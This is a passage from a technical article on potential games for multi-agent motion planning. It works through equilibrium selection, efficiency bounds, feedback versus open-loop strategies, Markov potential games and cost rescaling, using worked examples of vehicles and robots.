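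Without such a test, one can only estimate the current advantage. If a general solver is now more than four times as fast as Newton methods that had already overtaken ALGAMES, the factor of 22 from 2022 would shrink to about 5 or less. This assumes that the ratios carry over between tasks and machines, which they may not, and that the methods for minimising a potential have not improved since. In 2021, a planner for a few vehicles could need the reduction to run in real time. In late 2026, general solvers can handle six to eight cars in real time without it, at least when the costs are close to symmetric. The reduction probably still matters most with larger numbers of agents, or when a planner has to update its plan much more often than five to eight times a second.

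## Which equilibrium the potential selects, and how good it is

A game may have several equilibria, but a solver for the single control problem returns one plan for all the agents. For example, two vehicles that meet head-on on a wide track can both keep to their right or both keep to their left. Both plans are equilibria because a vehicle that changed sides alone would steer into the other. The solver returns at most one of these plans, and some games also have equilibria that do not minimise the potential.

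### Two vehicles meeting head-on

Let vehicle 1 drive east and vehicle 2 drive west along the same line. When they pass, they are x and y metres north of the line, with negative numbers for south. The swerves cost vehicle 1 x²/2 and vehicle 2 y²/2, and each also pays exp(−((x − y)/1.5)²) for being close to the other. This penalty is 1 in a square collision and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Both vehicles have the same penalty, so the game has the exact potential

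P(x, y) = (x² + y²)/2 + exp(−((x − y)/1.5)²).

Probine, Low and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?*, analyse this function as the shared cost of two robots whose goal is to stay apart. The function's slopes are zero at three points, listed in the first three rows of the table, and all three are equilibria of the game.

| Outcome | x, y | Cost to each vehicle | Potential |
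|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass on their right | −0.57, 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.886 |
| Both pass on their left | 0.57, −0.57 | 0.72 | 0.886 |
| Neither swerves | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both steer south | −0.57, −0.57 | 1.16 | 1.32 |

In the third row the vehicles collide, but neither gains by swerving alone. A vehicle that swerves x metres alone adds x²/2 to its cost function and lowers the penalty by only x²/2.25 at most. Both would be better off if they swerved in opposite directions.

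### Global minima, local minima and saddle points

The reduction theorem covers the first two rows because they are global minima of P. The point (0, 0) is a saddle. The matrix of second derivatives there has diagonal entries of 0.11 and off-diagonal entries of 0.89. The diagonal entries are positive, so P is at a minimum with respect to each vehicle's own swerve. But the matrix has a negative eigenvalue, −0.78, in the direction in which the vehicles move apart, so P falls if they move apart together.

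Probine and colleagues turn this into a general test. Where all slopes are zero, the agents are at a joint local minimum if the whole matrix is positive definite, and at a local equilibrium if each agent's diagonal block is positive definite. The first condition is stricter, so minimising the potential can miss equilibria. Kavuncu and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds only a subset of them.

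A solver can still stop at a saddle point. In the head-on game, a descent method that starts with no swerve stops immediately at the collision, because the gradient there is zero. Slightly perturbing the starting guess avoids this, and the direction of the perturbation determines the side on which the vehicles pass.

Trajectory optimisers such as iLQR generally find only a local minimum of P, which is a local Nash equilibrium. No agent can lower its own cost by changing its plan slightly, but a large change may lower it. Suppose a vehicle must get round a wall whose left end is two metres away and whose right end is ten metres away. The best route round the right end is a local minimum because all nearby routes go the same way, but the vehicle could lower its cost by going left, even if no other agent changed its plan. To check a computed plan, one can hold the other agents' plans fixed and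 solve each agent's own problem from several starting guesses. These N problems are not coupled, so the check takes fairly little computation.

*MultiNash-PF* (Bhatt, Askari and colleagues, 2024) deliberately searches for many local minima. In its hardest simulation, two vehicles that must stay three metres apart swap places around an obstacle with a radius of four metres, and the method finds six local equilibria. In two of them, the vehicles pass on opposite sides of the obstacle. In the other four, both take the same side and one yields. The yielding vehicle might do better by switching to the free side, which a local guarantee doesn't rule out.

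Restarting an ordinary optimiser from random guesses took 18.6 runs on average to find all six equilibria. The MultiNash-PF algorithm samples many rough trajectories, concentrates on those with a low potential, groups similar ones and runs the optimiser once per group. This cut the average time from 6.7 to 3.4 seconds. It still finds only minima of the potential, so it would miss an equilibrium at a saddle point.

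Equilibria of this kind become more varied over longer horizons. Probine and colleagues also study two robots that start at the same point on a line and move for several steps, with penalties for effort and proximity. With six steps, one equilibrium has the robots swap positions for no benefit, and deciding steps 4 and 5 jointly is enough to rule it out. With ten steps, there are more such equilibria, including one where the robots swap twice, and the best policy puts most weight on coordinating from step 3 to step 8.

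### When there is only one equilibrium

The game has at most one equilibrium if the potential P is strictly convex and differentiable in the agents' plans and no constraint ties one agent's options to another's. At an equilibrium, no agent can lower P alone, so P has no downward slope in any agent's own plan. Because P is differentiable, it also has no downward slope in any joint direction. For a convex function, such a point is a global minimum, and a strictly convex function has at most one. The game of the two agents on a line satisfies these conditions, so the equilibrium at ±1/4 is the only one.

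If the potential is not differentiable, a game can have equilibria that do not minimise it, even when it is strictly convex. Suppose two agents end at z_1 and z_2, and each minimises z_i²/10 + |z_1 − z_2|. The potential is strictly convex and its minimum is at z_1 = z_2 = 0. But both ending at 3 is also an equilibrium, because an agent that moves towards 0 alone lowers the first term by at most 0.6 per metre and raises the second by 1 per metre. Any common end position between −5 and 5 is an equilibrium. Shared constraints can also create extra equilibria, as with the two vehicles that had to stop a metre apart.

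The downward curvature of collision penalties usually makes the potential non-convex. If the penalty in the head-on game is multiplied by a weight γ, the potential is strictly convex only when γ is at most about 0.56, and then the only equilibrium is the one in which neither vehicle swerves. So in this game the equilibrium is unique only if the drivers put little weight on avoiding a collision. The dynamics of turning vehicles are another source of non-convexity.

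A game can have an equilibrium even when its potential P has no minimum. If the two agents on a line are rewarded for being apart, with q_1 = q_2 = −1.5, each agent's cost is still convex in its own end position. The unique equilibrium is z_1 = −1 and z_2 = 1, so each agent ends at the other's target. P has a saddle there and falls without limit as the agents move further apart, so a solver that minimises P would not converge.

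### The potential is not the joint cost

The solution differs from what a team would choose, because a team's total cost includes each pair's interaction twice and P includes it once. For the two agents on a line with q_1 = q_2 = 1, the equilibrium at ±1/4 has a total cost of 1.75, whereas minimising the total gives ±1/6 and a cost of about 1.667.

Both agents prefer the team's plan, which gives each a cost of 5/6 instead of 7/8, but it is not an equilibrium. Agent 1 could move alone from 1/6 to 5/18, nearer its target, which would lower its own cost from 0.833 to 0.796 and raise agent 2's to 0.920. In the head-on game, a team would have each vehicle swerve by 0.84 metres instead of 0.57, reducing the total cost from 1.45 to 1.28.

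Economists measure such losses with two ratios. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total, and the price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. On the line there is only one equilibrium, so both ratios are 1.05. In the head-on game the price of stability is 1.14 and the price of anarchy is 1.57. The worst equilibrium there is the one where neither vehicle swerves.

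With private and pairwise costs that are never negative, the loss at the potential's global minimum has a simple limit. Write D for the sum of the private costs and C for the sum of the pair terms, each counted once. Then P = D + C and the total cost is D + 2C, so the total lies between P and 2P for every plan. Let u* minimise P and let u° minimise the total. Then

total(u*) ≤ 2P(u*) ≤ 2P(u°) ≤ 2 total(u°).

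So the plan that minimises P costs at most twice the team's optimum, however many agents there are, and it can come close to that bound. For example, if a near miss costs two vehicles 1 each, and vehicle 1 can avoid it only by a detour that costs 1.01, vehicle 1 will not take the detour, and the total cost is 2 instead of 1.01.

Other equilibria have no such limit. Suppose two agents each have a cost of 0 if both go to place B, 10 if both go to place A, and 11 if they go to different places. Both going to A is an equilibrium with a total cost of 20, while the lowest possible total is 0. A local minimum of the potential can therefore be much worse than the global one, and the factor-of-two bound does not apply to a planner that stops at the first local minimum it finds.

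*How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (2022) estimates the efficiency lost to selfish behavior in urban traffic. It models driving as a congestion game in which cars compete for places on the road at particular times, and derives a bound on the price of anarchy that depends on the weight of personal costs relative to joint costs. Equilibria computed by multi-agent reinforcement learning were highly efficient in every scenario, and well within the bound. That is encouraging, but learning may not reach the worst equilibria, and Probine and colleagues note that the bound applies only to open-loop plans and restricted classes of games.

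### Reasons to expect the potential's optimum

When a game has several equilibria, one might still argue that agents will tend towards the one that optimises the potential. Two small games in Milchtaich's *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games* (2023) help test this. In both, each of two players chooses X or Y and wants a high payoff, so the potential is maximised.

| Player 1, player 2 | Payoffs in game A | Payoffs in game B | Potential of both games |
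|---|---|---|---|
| X, X | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 3 |
| X, Y | −1, 0 | 0, −3 | 0 |
| Y, X | 0, −1 | −3, 0 | 0 |
| Y, Y | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |

In both games, both players choosing X is an equilibrium and so is both choosing Y.

Players who take turns improving their own payoffs always reach an equilibrium in a finite potential game, but not necessarily the one that optimizes the potential. Starting from X, Y, they end at X, X if player 2 moves first and at Y, Y if player 1 does. The procedure tends to move away from saddle points, however. In the head-on game, if vehicle 2 drifts one centimetre north of the line, vehicle 1's best reply is to move about 8 centimetres south. Vehicle 2's best reply is then about 35 centimetres north, and the replies converge to the equilibrium where both pass on their right.

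Adding noise favours the potential's maximum more strongly. In log-linear learning, one randomly chosen player at a time picks a new option, each with probability proportional to exp(payoff/τ), where τ sets the amount of noise. In the long run, the share of time spent at each outcome is proportional to exp(potential/τ). With τ = 0.5, play is at X, X about 98% of the time in both games. *Distributed Planning for Serving Cooperative Tasks with Time Windows* (2021) recommends this kind of learning for teams whose potential games have poor equilibria. But it relies on many repetitions, which two drivers who meet once at a crossing don't have.

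Ui (1998), in *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games*, supplies an argument that needs no repetition. Suppose that the players' payoffs are as described with probability 1 − ε, and that otherwise at least one player is committed to some action whatever the others do. If a game with finitely many actions has a unique potential maximiser, the altered game has an equilibrium in which the players choose it with probability at least

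1 − ε (G* − G″)/(G* − G′),

where G*, G′ and G″ are the highest, second-highest and lowest values of the potential. In the two games above this is 1 − 1.5ε, so a 1% doubt costs at most 1.5 percentage points. Many equilibria do not survive such doubts. However, Ui remarks that the maximiser need not be the only one that does. The guarantee also weakens if the players have private information to begin with. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (2025) contains an example in which no ordinary Bayesian equilibrium is robust, even one that maximises the expected potential.

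Milchtaich interprets the potential as a sum of incentives. If players switch strategies one after another, the payoff changes they get from their own switches add up to the change in the potential. Going from Y, Y to X, X, the first player to switch loses 1 and the second gains 3, so the potential rises by 2. If one player strays from Y, Y, the other has more to gain by following (3) than the first has by returning (1).

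His two games also illustrate the main objection. They have the same potential, which is highest at X, X, but both players prefer X, X in game A and Y, Y in game B. In game B, the potential therefore selects the equilibrium that is worse for both players. X is safer there, since it never gives less than 0 and Y can give −3, but players who can talk beforehand would probably choose Y, Y. A planner that follows the rule in *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (2023) would also choose Y, Y, because it lists all combinations of a few manoeuvres and picks the Nash equilibrium with the lowest sum of costs.

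None of these arguments helps in the head-on game, where passing right and passing left have the same potential. Drivers settle it by convention, and Bhatt, Askari and colleagues point out that some cultures yield to the right and others to the left. Crossings often have a near-tie too. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (2020), Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found two kinds of equilibrium for two crossing vehicles. The vehicle that goes first has a slightly lower cost than the one that waits, so neither equilibrium is better for both. With three vehicles they found eight kinds, one for each of the six orders of passing and two in which everyone circles the middle, clockwise or anticlockwise. *Learning Game-Theoretic Models of Multiagent Trajectories Using Implicit Layers* (2020) calls this multiplicity of equilibria a form of incompleteness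 in game theory, which cannot always make a unique prediction.

### When each agent solves its own copy

Multiple equilibria do little harm when one computer plans for everyone. But if each agent solves its own copy of the whole problem and carries out only its own part, as in planners that use imagined potential games, the agents may find different equilibria. In the head-on game, vehicle 1 might compute "both pass right" and vehicle 2 "both pass left". Both then steer south, which is not an equilibrium, and each has a cost of 1.16, more than if neither had swerved.

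The problem also arises outside potential games. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) describes a chase in which the pursuer plans for an equilibrium where the evader turns right at the boundary, while the evader plans for one where it turns left. Frequent replanning can repair such a mismatch, but if two vehicles notice it at the same time, both may dodge back.

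Agents that run the same deterministic solver on the same data from the same starting guess will choose the same equilibrium, which suits a fleet with one owner. When two equilibria are nearly tied, however, small differences in the agents' measurements could lead them to choose different ones. A robot among people can't rely on a shared solver, so it has to work out which equilibrium they are following. Peters and colleagues have the robot solve the game from many random starting strategies, give more weight to the solutions that best predict the observed motion, and carry out its part of the most likely one. In 100 simulated encounters of three agents, this lowered the costs of all three compared with a robot that stuck to a randomly chosen equilibrium. The simulated humans followed equilibria of the robot's own model, which real people may not. With five agents and 150 candidate solutions,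 updating all the candidates took 19.7 seconds and a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average, which is too slow for a moving robot.

In the hardware test of MultiNash-PF, a wheeled robot and a person swapped places. The robot computed both ways of passing in advance, compared the person's path so far with each, and committed to one when it fitted clearly better. The person yielded left or right at random, and the robot avoided a collision in all ten trials.

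This works because the person commits first. Two robots that each wait for the other to reveal a choice could wait indefinitely or keep copying each other. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives each agent a numerical opinion about each choice, such as left or right, and lets the opinions evolve until the agents commit. In one demonstration, two robot arms settle on opposite halves of a table before they reach for their cubes.

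## Fixed plans versus strategies that react to the state

The reduction theorem applies to agents that fix their plans at the start. However, vehicles and people usually keep watching one another, and each can predict how the others will respond to its next action. An agent that deviates then changes the other agents' controls as well as its own path, so step 2 of the proof, which keeps the residual constant, no longer holds, and the equilibrium changes.

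### Two agents who look once

Take the two agents on a line again, with targets 1 and −1 and weights q_1 = q_2 = 1, and split the unit of time into two halves. Each agent moves during the first half, sees both positions, and then chooses its move for the second half. Let a_i be agent i's position halfway and z_i its end position. Covering a distance m in half a unit of time costs at least 2m², so agent 1 pays

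J_1 = 2a_1² + 2(z_1 − a_1)² + (z_1 − 1)² + (z_1 − z_2)²,

and agent 2 pays the mirror image.

To find the feedback equilibrium, one works backwards. Halfway through, a_1 and a_2 are given. Setting the derivative of J_1 with respect to z_1 and that of J_2 with respect to z_2 to zero, and dividing by 2, gives

4z_1 − z_2 = 2a_1 + 1,

4z_2 − z_1 = 2a_2 − 1,

and therefore

z_1 = (8a_1 + 2a_2 + 3)/15,

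z_2 = (2a_1 + 8a_2 − 3)/15.

These are the agents' rules for the second half. Agent 2's rule contains a_1 because agent 2 wants to end near agent 1. For every unit agent 1 advances in the first half, agent 2 ends 2/15 of a unit further in the same direction.

Agent 1 takes this into account when it chooses a_1. A small change in a_1 also changes z_1, but this has no first-order effect on J_1 because z_1 is already agent 1's best choice. The condition for a_1 is therefore

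4a_1 − 4(z_1 − a_1) − (2/15) · 2(z_1 − z_2) = 0,

which simplifies to 2a_1 = z_1 + (z_1 − z_2)/15. Without the last term, agent 1 would be halfway to its end position at half-time, as in the open-loop equilibrium, where a_1 = 1/8 and z_1 = 1/4. With it, and with z_2 = −z_1 by symmetry, 2a_1 = 17z_1/15. The rule for the second half gives 5z_1 = 2a_1 + 1. Together they yield z_1 = 15/58, about 0.259, and a_1 = 17/116, about 0.147.

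Each agent hurries at first to get the other to follow. Since both do this, neither succeeds, and they end slightly further apart. Each has a cost of 0.885, compared with 0.875 in the open-loop equilibrium, so in this game both would be better off if neither could observe the state.

### Why the single control problem no longer fits

If the single decision-maker of the reduction can also observe the state halfway through, its conditions for the second half are the same two equations as the agents', so it uses the same rules. In the first half it still sends the agents to 1/8 and −1/8. If agent 1 goes further, agent 2 follows and ends further from its own target. This raises the decision-maker's cost by 2/15 per unit that agent 1 advances, but agent 1's own cost does not include this increase. If agent 2 keeps to the decision-maker's solution, including its rule for the second half, agent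 1 does better to go to 4/27 (about 0.148), which lowers its cost by 1/648 (about 0.0015).

One might hope that a different potential function would give the feedback equilibrium, but the four-step cycle rules out any exact potential. Let agent 1 either stand still throughout or move to 1/2 in the first half and stop there. Let agent 2 stand still in the first half, and then either stay or walk to wherever agent 1 is. Starting with agent 1 standing still and agent 2 staying:

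- agent 1 switches to moving, and its cost stays at 1;
- agent 2 switches to following, and its cost rises from 5/4 to 11/4;
- agent 1 switches back to standing still, and its cost rises from 3/4 to 1;
- agent 2 switches back to staying, and its cost does not change, because agent 1 is at 0 and there is nowhere to follow it.

The changes sum to 7/4 instead of zero. The dynamics are decoupled and the pairwise costs are symmetric, which is enough for an exact potential over fixed plans but not over strategies like "follow agent 1".

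### A split over strategies

The decomposition theorem of Guo and Zhang explains where the difficulty lies. Let φ_i be agent i's strategy and V_i(φ) its total cost when the agents use the strategies φ = (φ_1, …, φ_N). For any given sets of permitted strategies, the game has an exact potential Φ if and only if

V_i(φ) = Φ(φ) + U_i(φ_−i) for every agent i.

Here U_i depends only on the others' strategies. The proof is the same as for one-shot games and uses no property of the dynamics.

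The difficulty is finding a suitable Φ, because U_i may depend on the other agents' rules but not on the actions those rules produce. In the two-half game, agent 2's effort is part of its own cost, and its following rule makes that effort depend on agent 1's movement. With fixed plans, the decision-maker's function could include the effort because agent 1's residual cancelled it. With following rules, the residual no longer cancels it when agent 1 changes its rule.

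Guo and Zhang also distinguish a closed-loop potential game, which has a potential for one given starting state, from a Markov potential game, which has one for every starting state. Strategies that minimise the potential from every starting state form an equilibrium wherever the game starts.

The theorem also explains why a wider class of strategies makes the condition stricter. An exact potential has to match the change in an agent's cost for every switch of strategy the agent could make, and a wider class adds switches without removing any. Fixed plans are full-state rules that ignore the state, and own-state rules are full-state rules that ignore the other agents' states. So an exact potential over full-state rules is also an exact potential over own-state rules and over fixed plans. The two-half game shows that the converse fails.

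### Rules that use only the agent's own state

Guo and Zhang call a game distributed if each agent's dynamics are decoupled from the others' and its control depends only on time and its own state. In such a game, the cost split from the reduction theorem is again enough to give an exact potential. Since the other agents' controls don't depend on agent i's state, changing agent i's rule leaves their states and controls unchanged, so the residual stays constant. The result doesn't require smoothness, and it allows random disturbances that may depend on each agent's own state and control.

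Without disturbances, own-state rules add little, because each rule produces one path from a given start and the equilibrium still ends at ±1/4. With disturbances, they let an agent correct its own drift. Suppose that random gusts shift the agents just before half-time, independently and by zero on average, and that one gust blows agent 2 from −1/8 to 1/4. Its fixed plan would then take it to 1/8. With an own-state rule, agent 2 expects agent 1 to end at 1/4 on average, so it chooses z_2 = (2a_2 − 1 + 1/4)/4 and ends at −1/16, much closer to its target.

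Agent 1 still goes to 1/4 because it isn't watching agent 2. If it observed agent 2, it would do better to go to about 0.297. Restricting each agent to strategies that depend only on its own state thus makes a potential easier to find but weakens the resulting equilibrium, which only guarantees that no agent gains by switching to another strategy of the same kind. That guarantee suits drones that cannot sense one another, but it is too weak for drivers, who can see the other cars and react to them.

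Hosseinirad, Salizzoni and colleagues (2023) find in *On Linear Quadratic Potential Games* that symmetric coupling also suffices for linear-quadratic games in discrete time. Vehicles keeping formation meet this condition if the two vehicles in each pair give the same weight to errors in the distance between them. A game between firms that sell from their own stocks at a price that falls linearly with total sales also meets it.

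They also prove that an equilibrium exists in these games, but finding it is harder than with fixed plans. The Riccati recursion normally gives a rule that uses everyone's state, but here each player's rule can use only their own. When these own-state rules are optimised directly, the gains from different time steps multiply together. For example, with x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t and u_t = −k_t x_t, the state after two steps is (a − bk_1)(a − bk_0)x_0, so the cost is no longer quadratic in the gains. Gradient descent is only known to reach a stationary point of this problem.

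### Rules that use everyone's state

When all agents react to the whole state, the condition can become almost as strict as requiring the agents to be a team. Guo and Zhang's theorem about identical costs, illustrated earlier by two people pushing a trolley, is the extreme case. It assumes that each agent's control matrix has full row rank, so any one agent could steer the system anywhere, whatever the others did.

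The rank condition does not hold for separate vehicles, because one car's engine cannot move another car. The theorem therefore does not apply to them, so it does not imply that they need identical costs. But the cycle above shows that they can also lack an exact potential.

Hosseinirad and colleagues make the comparison with fixed plans most directly. They take two agents and one shared number as the state,

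x_{t+1} = a x_t + b_1 u_{1,t} + b_2 u_{2,t},

and each agent pays for the squared state and for the squares and product of the controls. With fixed plans, an exact potential requires both agents to give the same weight to the state and to the product u_1u_2. They may give different weights to effort. With full-state rules, the effort weights must also agree, including what agent 2 pays for agent 1's effort. Only the costs of the first step face a looser condition.

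If agent 2 changes its gain in the first step, the state changes, and agent 1's rule for the second step changes agent 1's effort in response, which affects agent 1's cost. The cross-derivative of agent 1's cost with respect to the gains therefore contains its weight on its own effort. An exact potential requires agent 2's cost to have the same cross-derivative for all gains, which is possible only if agent 2's cost puts the same weight on agent 1's effort.

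This rules out the most ordinary cost structure, in which the agents share a target and each is penalized only for its own fuel use. Hosseinirad and colleagues point out that two earlier papers had presented such games as potential games under full-state feedback, when they are potential games only over fixed plans. Their proof covers a one-dimensional state, and they expect much the same conditions in higher dimensions, with slight relaxations for particular system matrices.

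In special cases, a single control problem can still yield a feedback equilibrium. Fonseca-Morales shows that, even without an exact potential, the decision-maker's rule is an equilibrium if, at every state, each agent's prescribed action also minimises the expected future value of that agent's residual. The two-half game fails this condition because agent 1's residual subtracts agent 2's private costs and falls by 2/15 for each unit that agent 1 advances beyond 1/8.

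In games where agents respond to the average of the others, relaxing the exact potential condition to an approximate one helps less with feedback strategies than with fixed plans (Li and Zhang, 2026, *Closed-loop α-Potential Stochastic Differential Games via a BSDE Approach*). For fixed plans, the error α is at most a constant divided by the number of agents, N, whereas Li and Zhang's bound for feedback strategies need not shrink as N grows. *Limit Theory for N-Player α-Potential Games* (2026) notes that the two kinds of strategy become equivalent in the limit of infinitely many agents. This is compatible with Li and Zhang's result because α has to cover every permitted strategy, including ones that no agent would use in equilibrium.

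### Markov potential games

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents learn from the rewards they receive, face the same problem in discrete time. Their standard model is a Markov game, in which the agents observe a state at each step and choose actions, which determine their rewards and the probabilities of the next state. Each agent maximises its discounted sum of rewards. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, ask whether a Markov game has a potential whenever the one-shot game at each state has one.

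One of their examples shows that it need not. There are two agents, A and B, and two states. At every step, A gets a reward of 2 and B gets nothing in state 0, and the rewards are reversed in state 1. Since no action affects the current reward, the one-shot game at each state is trivially a potential game. But each agent also chooses 0 or 1, and the state changes if and only if their choices differ. In state 0, A wants the choices to match so that the game stays there, and B wants them to differ, as in matching pennies.

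The whole game is not a Markov potential game. Leonardos and colleagues prove that every Markov potential game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises, and this game has no such equilibrium. If A always made the same choice in state 0, B would make the other choice and move the game to state 1.

Another of their games shows that agents with similar interests can also lack an exact potential. In one state, two agents play a version of the football and fashion show game, and they stay in that state only as long as both choose one particular option. Each agent's policy affects how long they stay there, and so how often the other agent receives its residual.

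A Markov potential game can even contain a state where the agents' immediate interests are directly opposed. In a third example, two agents play a game whose rewards always add up to the same total. At the next step, each agent receives what the other won, scaled up to cancel the discounting, so each agent's discounted total over the two steps is the same whoever wins. The example is rather artificial, because neither agent has any reason to care about the outcome.

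### Learning an equilibrium without a model

Markov potential games are of interest mainly because agents can find an equilibrium by learning separately. In independent policy gradient, each agent repeatedly adjusts its action probabilities in the direction that raises its own expected reward. All agents do this at the same time, without knowing the others' rewards. In a general game, this process may cycle. According to earlier work cited by Hosseinirad and colleagues, policy gradient is not guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium in infinite-horizon linear-quadratic games, even when it starts nearby.

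An exact potential removes this problem. With respect to agent i's own policy, the gradient of its reward equals the gradient of the potential, so the agents' separate steps together make one step of gradient ascent on the potential. Leonardos and colleagues prove that some policy among the first T iterations is an approximate equilibrium with error ε, where T grows as 1/ε² if the agents know their gradients exactly. If the agents estimate their gradients from sampled play, the bound on T grows as 1/ε⁶, so reducing the error tenfold multiplies the bound by a million.

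These are worst-case bounds, and learning is much faster in practice. In one experiment, eight agents chose among four locations and preferred crowded ones, but if more than four chose the same location, everyone moved to a state with much lower rewards. They could leave that state only by spreading out evenly. In all the reported runs, the agents learned to split between the two best locations and to spread out when they had to. Their step size was 0.0001, whereas the theorem would have required about 0.00000001. Because the agents' actions affect the next state here, having a potential game at each state is not enough for the theorem to cover the whole game.

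*Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (Fox, McAleer and colleagues, 2021) proves convergence for natural policy gradient, a variant of policy gradient that keeps making large updates when the ordinary gradient is small. Each agent multiplies the probability of an action by a factor that grows exponentially with how much better than average the action is. The policies themselves converge, which is stronger than a guarantee that holds only at some iteration. The proof requires a small constant step size and gives no convergence rate. In experiments with routing and congestion games, natural policy gradient was faster than ordinary policy gradient. Both methods may reach different equilibria from different starting policies, and neither is guaranteed to reach the maximum of the potential.

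Having a Markov potential is a stricter requirement than it may seem. Fox and colleagues give the example of agents travelling through a road network, where each road's cost depends on how many agents use it and the state contains everyone's position. They use Rosenthal's function as the potential, but this can fail when drivers react to one another's positions. Suppose driver 1 can go north or south at the same cost, and neither route shares roads with driver 2's. Driver 2 starts by always taking the fast road, then adopts the rule "take the slow road if driver 1 went north, and the fast one otherwise". If driver 1 is going north, this raises driver 2's cost. Driver 1 can then switch to south, driver 2 can drop the rule, and driver 1 can switch back to north, all without changing their costs. Both drivers are back to their original strategies, but the changes in cost do not sum to zero,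 so there is no exact potential. The example works if drivers choose routes without reacting to one another's positions, since Rosenthal's argument then applies to whole routes.

Restricting each player to a policy that depends only on its own state also helps with learning. *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* describes recent work on independent policy gradient in noisy linear-quadratic games. The convergence analysis in that work relies on this restriction.

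### Replanning as an approximation to feedback

Robots usually obtain a reactive strategy by replanning, as Potential iLQR does. In the two-half game, replanning at half-time gives exactly the decision-maker's rules. The table compares these rules with the alternatives by showing the end positions of agents 1 and 2, without a gust and after the earlier gust that shifts agent 2 by 3/8.

| Strategies | Without a gust | With a gust |
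|---|---|---|
| Fixed plans | 0.250, −0.250 | 0.250, 0.125 |
| Own-state rules | 0.250, −0.250 | 0.250, −0.063 |
| Replanning from both positions | 0.250, −0.250 | 0.300, −0.050 |
| Feedback equilibrium | 0.259, −0.259 | 0.309, −0.059 |

Replanning captures most of the response to the gust, and each position differs from its value in the feedback equilibrium by only 0.009. Compared with the fixed plan, replanning lowers agent 2's cost for the second half from 1.31 to 1.21. It raises agent 1's cost from 0.61 to 0.67, because agent 2 no longer stays close to agent 1.

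Each time an agent replans, it takes the others' plans as fixed, although they will replan too. In games with noise, *Distributed games with jumps* defines open-loop strategies as ones that may respond to the initial state and to the disturbances as they occur. If agents responded to disturbances, such as gusts of wind, but not to one another's decisions, treating the others' plans as fixed would be harmless, and the replanned rules would be an exact equilibrium. But an agent that sees only positions cannot tell whether another agent was pushed by a gust or moved on purpose, so the other agent can deliberately move further and get the same response as if a gust had pushed it.

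The gain from this is 1/648 with q = 1, about 0.2% of the agent's cost, and it grows with the coupling. If both agents give the gap a weight of 10 instead of 1, the open-loop equilibrium ends at ±0.045 and the feedback equilibrium at ±0.052. An agent that knows the other will replan can then gain 0.023, or 2.3% of its cost. This suggests that replanning is a good approximation for loosely coupled agents and a worse one for tightly coupled ones. A driver who knows that a robot car replans several times a second can edge into the junction and count on its next plan to make room. Within a fleet that one operator controls, no agent exploits the others' replanning.

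Planners that look a fixed time ahead introduce a separate error because each new plan moves the final time forward. Suppose the two agents replan every half unit of time but always plan for a full unit ahead. They reach ±1/8 after the first half unit, as before, but then plan as if they had another whole unit left, so they move more slowly. At time 1 they are at ±13/64, about ±0.203, instead of ±0.25, and if they continue they drift towards ±1/3. With a real deadline, this error of 0.047 is about five times as large as the one from ignoring the other agent's reactions. A car on a long journey has no such deadline, and the moving horizon matters less than whether the horizon is long enough to include the encounter.

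Unlike replanning, a solver such as iLQGames accounts for agents anticipating each other's reactions, but it needs more computing time. In the two-half game this anticipation also leaves both agents worse off, so a planner for a cooperative fleet would have no reason to use such a solver. A robot that has to predict self-interested drivers has a better reason to use one, since the drivers may well anticipate its reactions whether or not it anticipates theirs.

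## Asymmetric costs: rescaling, approximation and the size of the error

Many encounters fail the exact-potential condition because one agent cares more about the interaction than the other does. One of the earlier versions of the two agents on a line shows what one can do about it, with targets of 1 and −1 and weights of q_1 = 1 and q_2 = 3 on the gap between them. In terms of the end positions z_1 and z_2, the costs are

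J_1 = z_1² + (z_1 − 1)² + (z_1 − z_2)²,

J_2 = z_2² + (z_2 + 1)² + 3(z_1 − z_2)².

The cross-derivatives are −2 and −6, which rules out an exact potential, and the equilibrium is at z_1 = 1/3 and z_2 = 0.

To get a single control problem anyway, one could give both agents the average weight of 2, which yields a potential with its minimum at z_1 = 1/6 and z_2 = −1/6. From there, agent 1 could lower its cost of 5/6 by 1/27, about 4%, by moving to 5/18. Agent 2 could lower its cost of 19/18 by 1/45, about 2%, by moving to −1/10. Averaging therefore gives an approximate equilibrium with an error of 1/27, but in this game one can avoid the error.

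### Dividing a cost by a constant

Dividing agent 2's cost by 3 changes none of its preferences, and both agents then have a weight of 1 on the gap. The rescaled game has the exact potential

P = z_1² + (z_1 − 1)² + [z_2² + (z_2 + 1)²]/3 + (z_1 − z_2)²,

whose minimum is at 1/3 and 0, the true equilibrium. For the original costs, P is a weighted potential with weights 1 and 3. In the control problem, agent 2's effort now costs u_2²/3 instead of u_2². The smaller weight doesn't mean that agent 2 matters less. Its private costs count for less relative to the gap, which is what q_2 = 3 meant in the first place. One side effect is that the factor-of-two bound on the total cost at the potential's minimum now applies to the sum of the rescaled costs.

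The same trick works for any two agents whose pairwise costs are positive multiples of one function. It also works for larger groups if the weights have the right structure. Suppose agent i pays q_ij K(x_i, x_j) for being near agent j, where K is symmetric. One then needs positive constants w_i such that

q_ij / w_i = q_ji / w_j for every pair.

The traffic model with weights γ_i τ_j, agent i's sensitivity times agent j's influence, always meets this condition. Dividing agent i's cost by γ_i/τ_i leaves the weight τ_i τ_j, which is the same for both agents in a pair. In the earlier example, the pedestrian had a weight of 100 and the lorry a weight of 1, and after rescaling both have 10. Rescaling also divides the pedestrian's private costs by 10 and multiplies the lorry's by 10, so the pedestrian does most of the avoiding in the single planner's solution. This outcome may be undesirable, but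 it is an equilibrium of the game as described.

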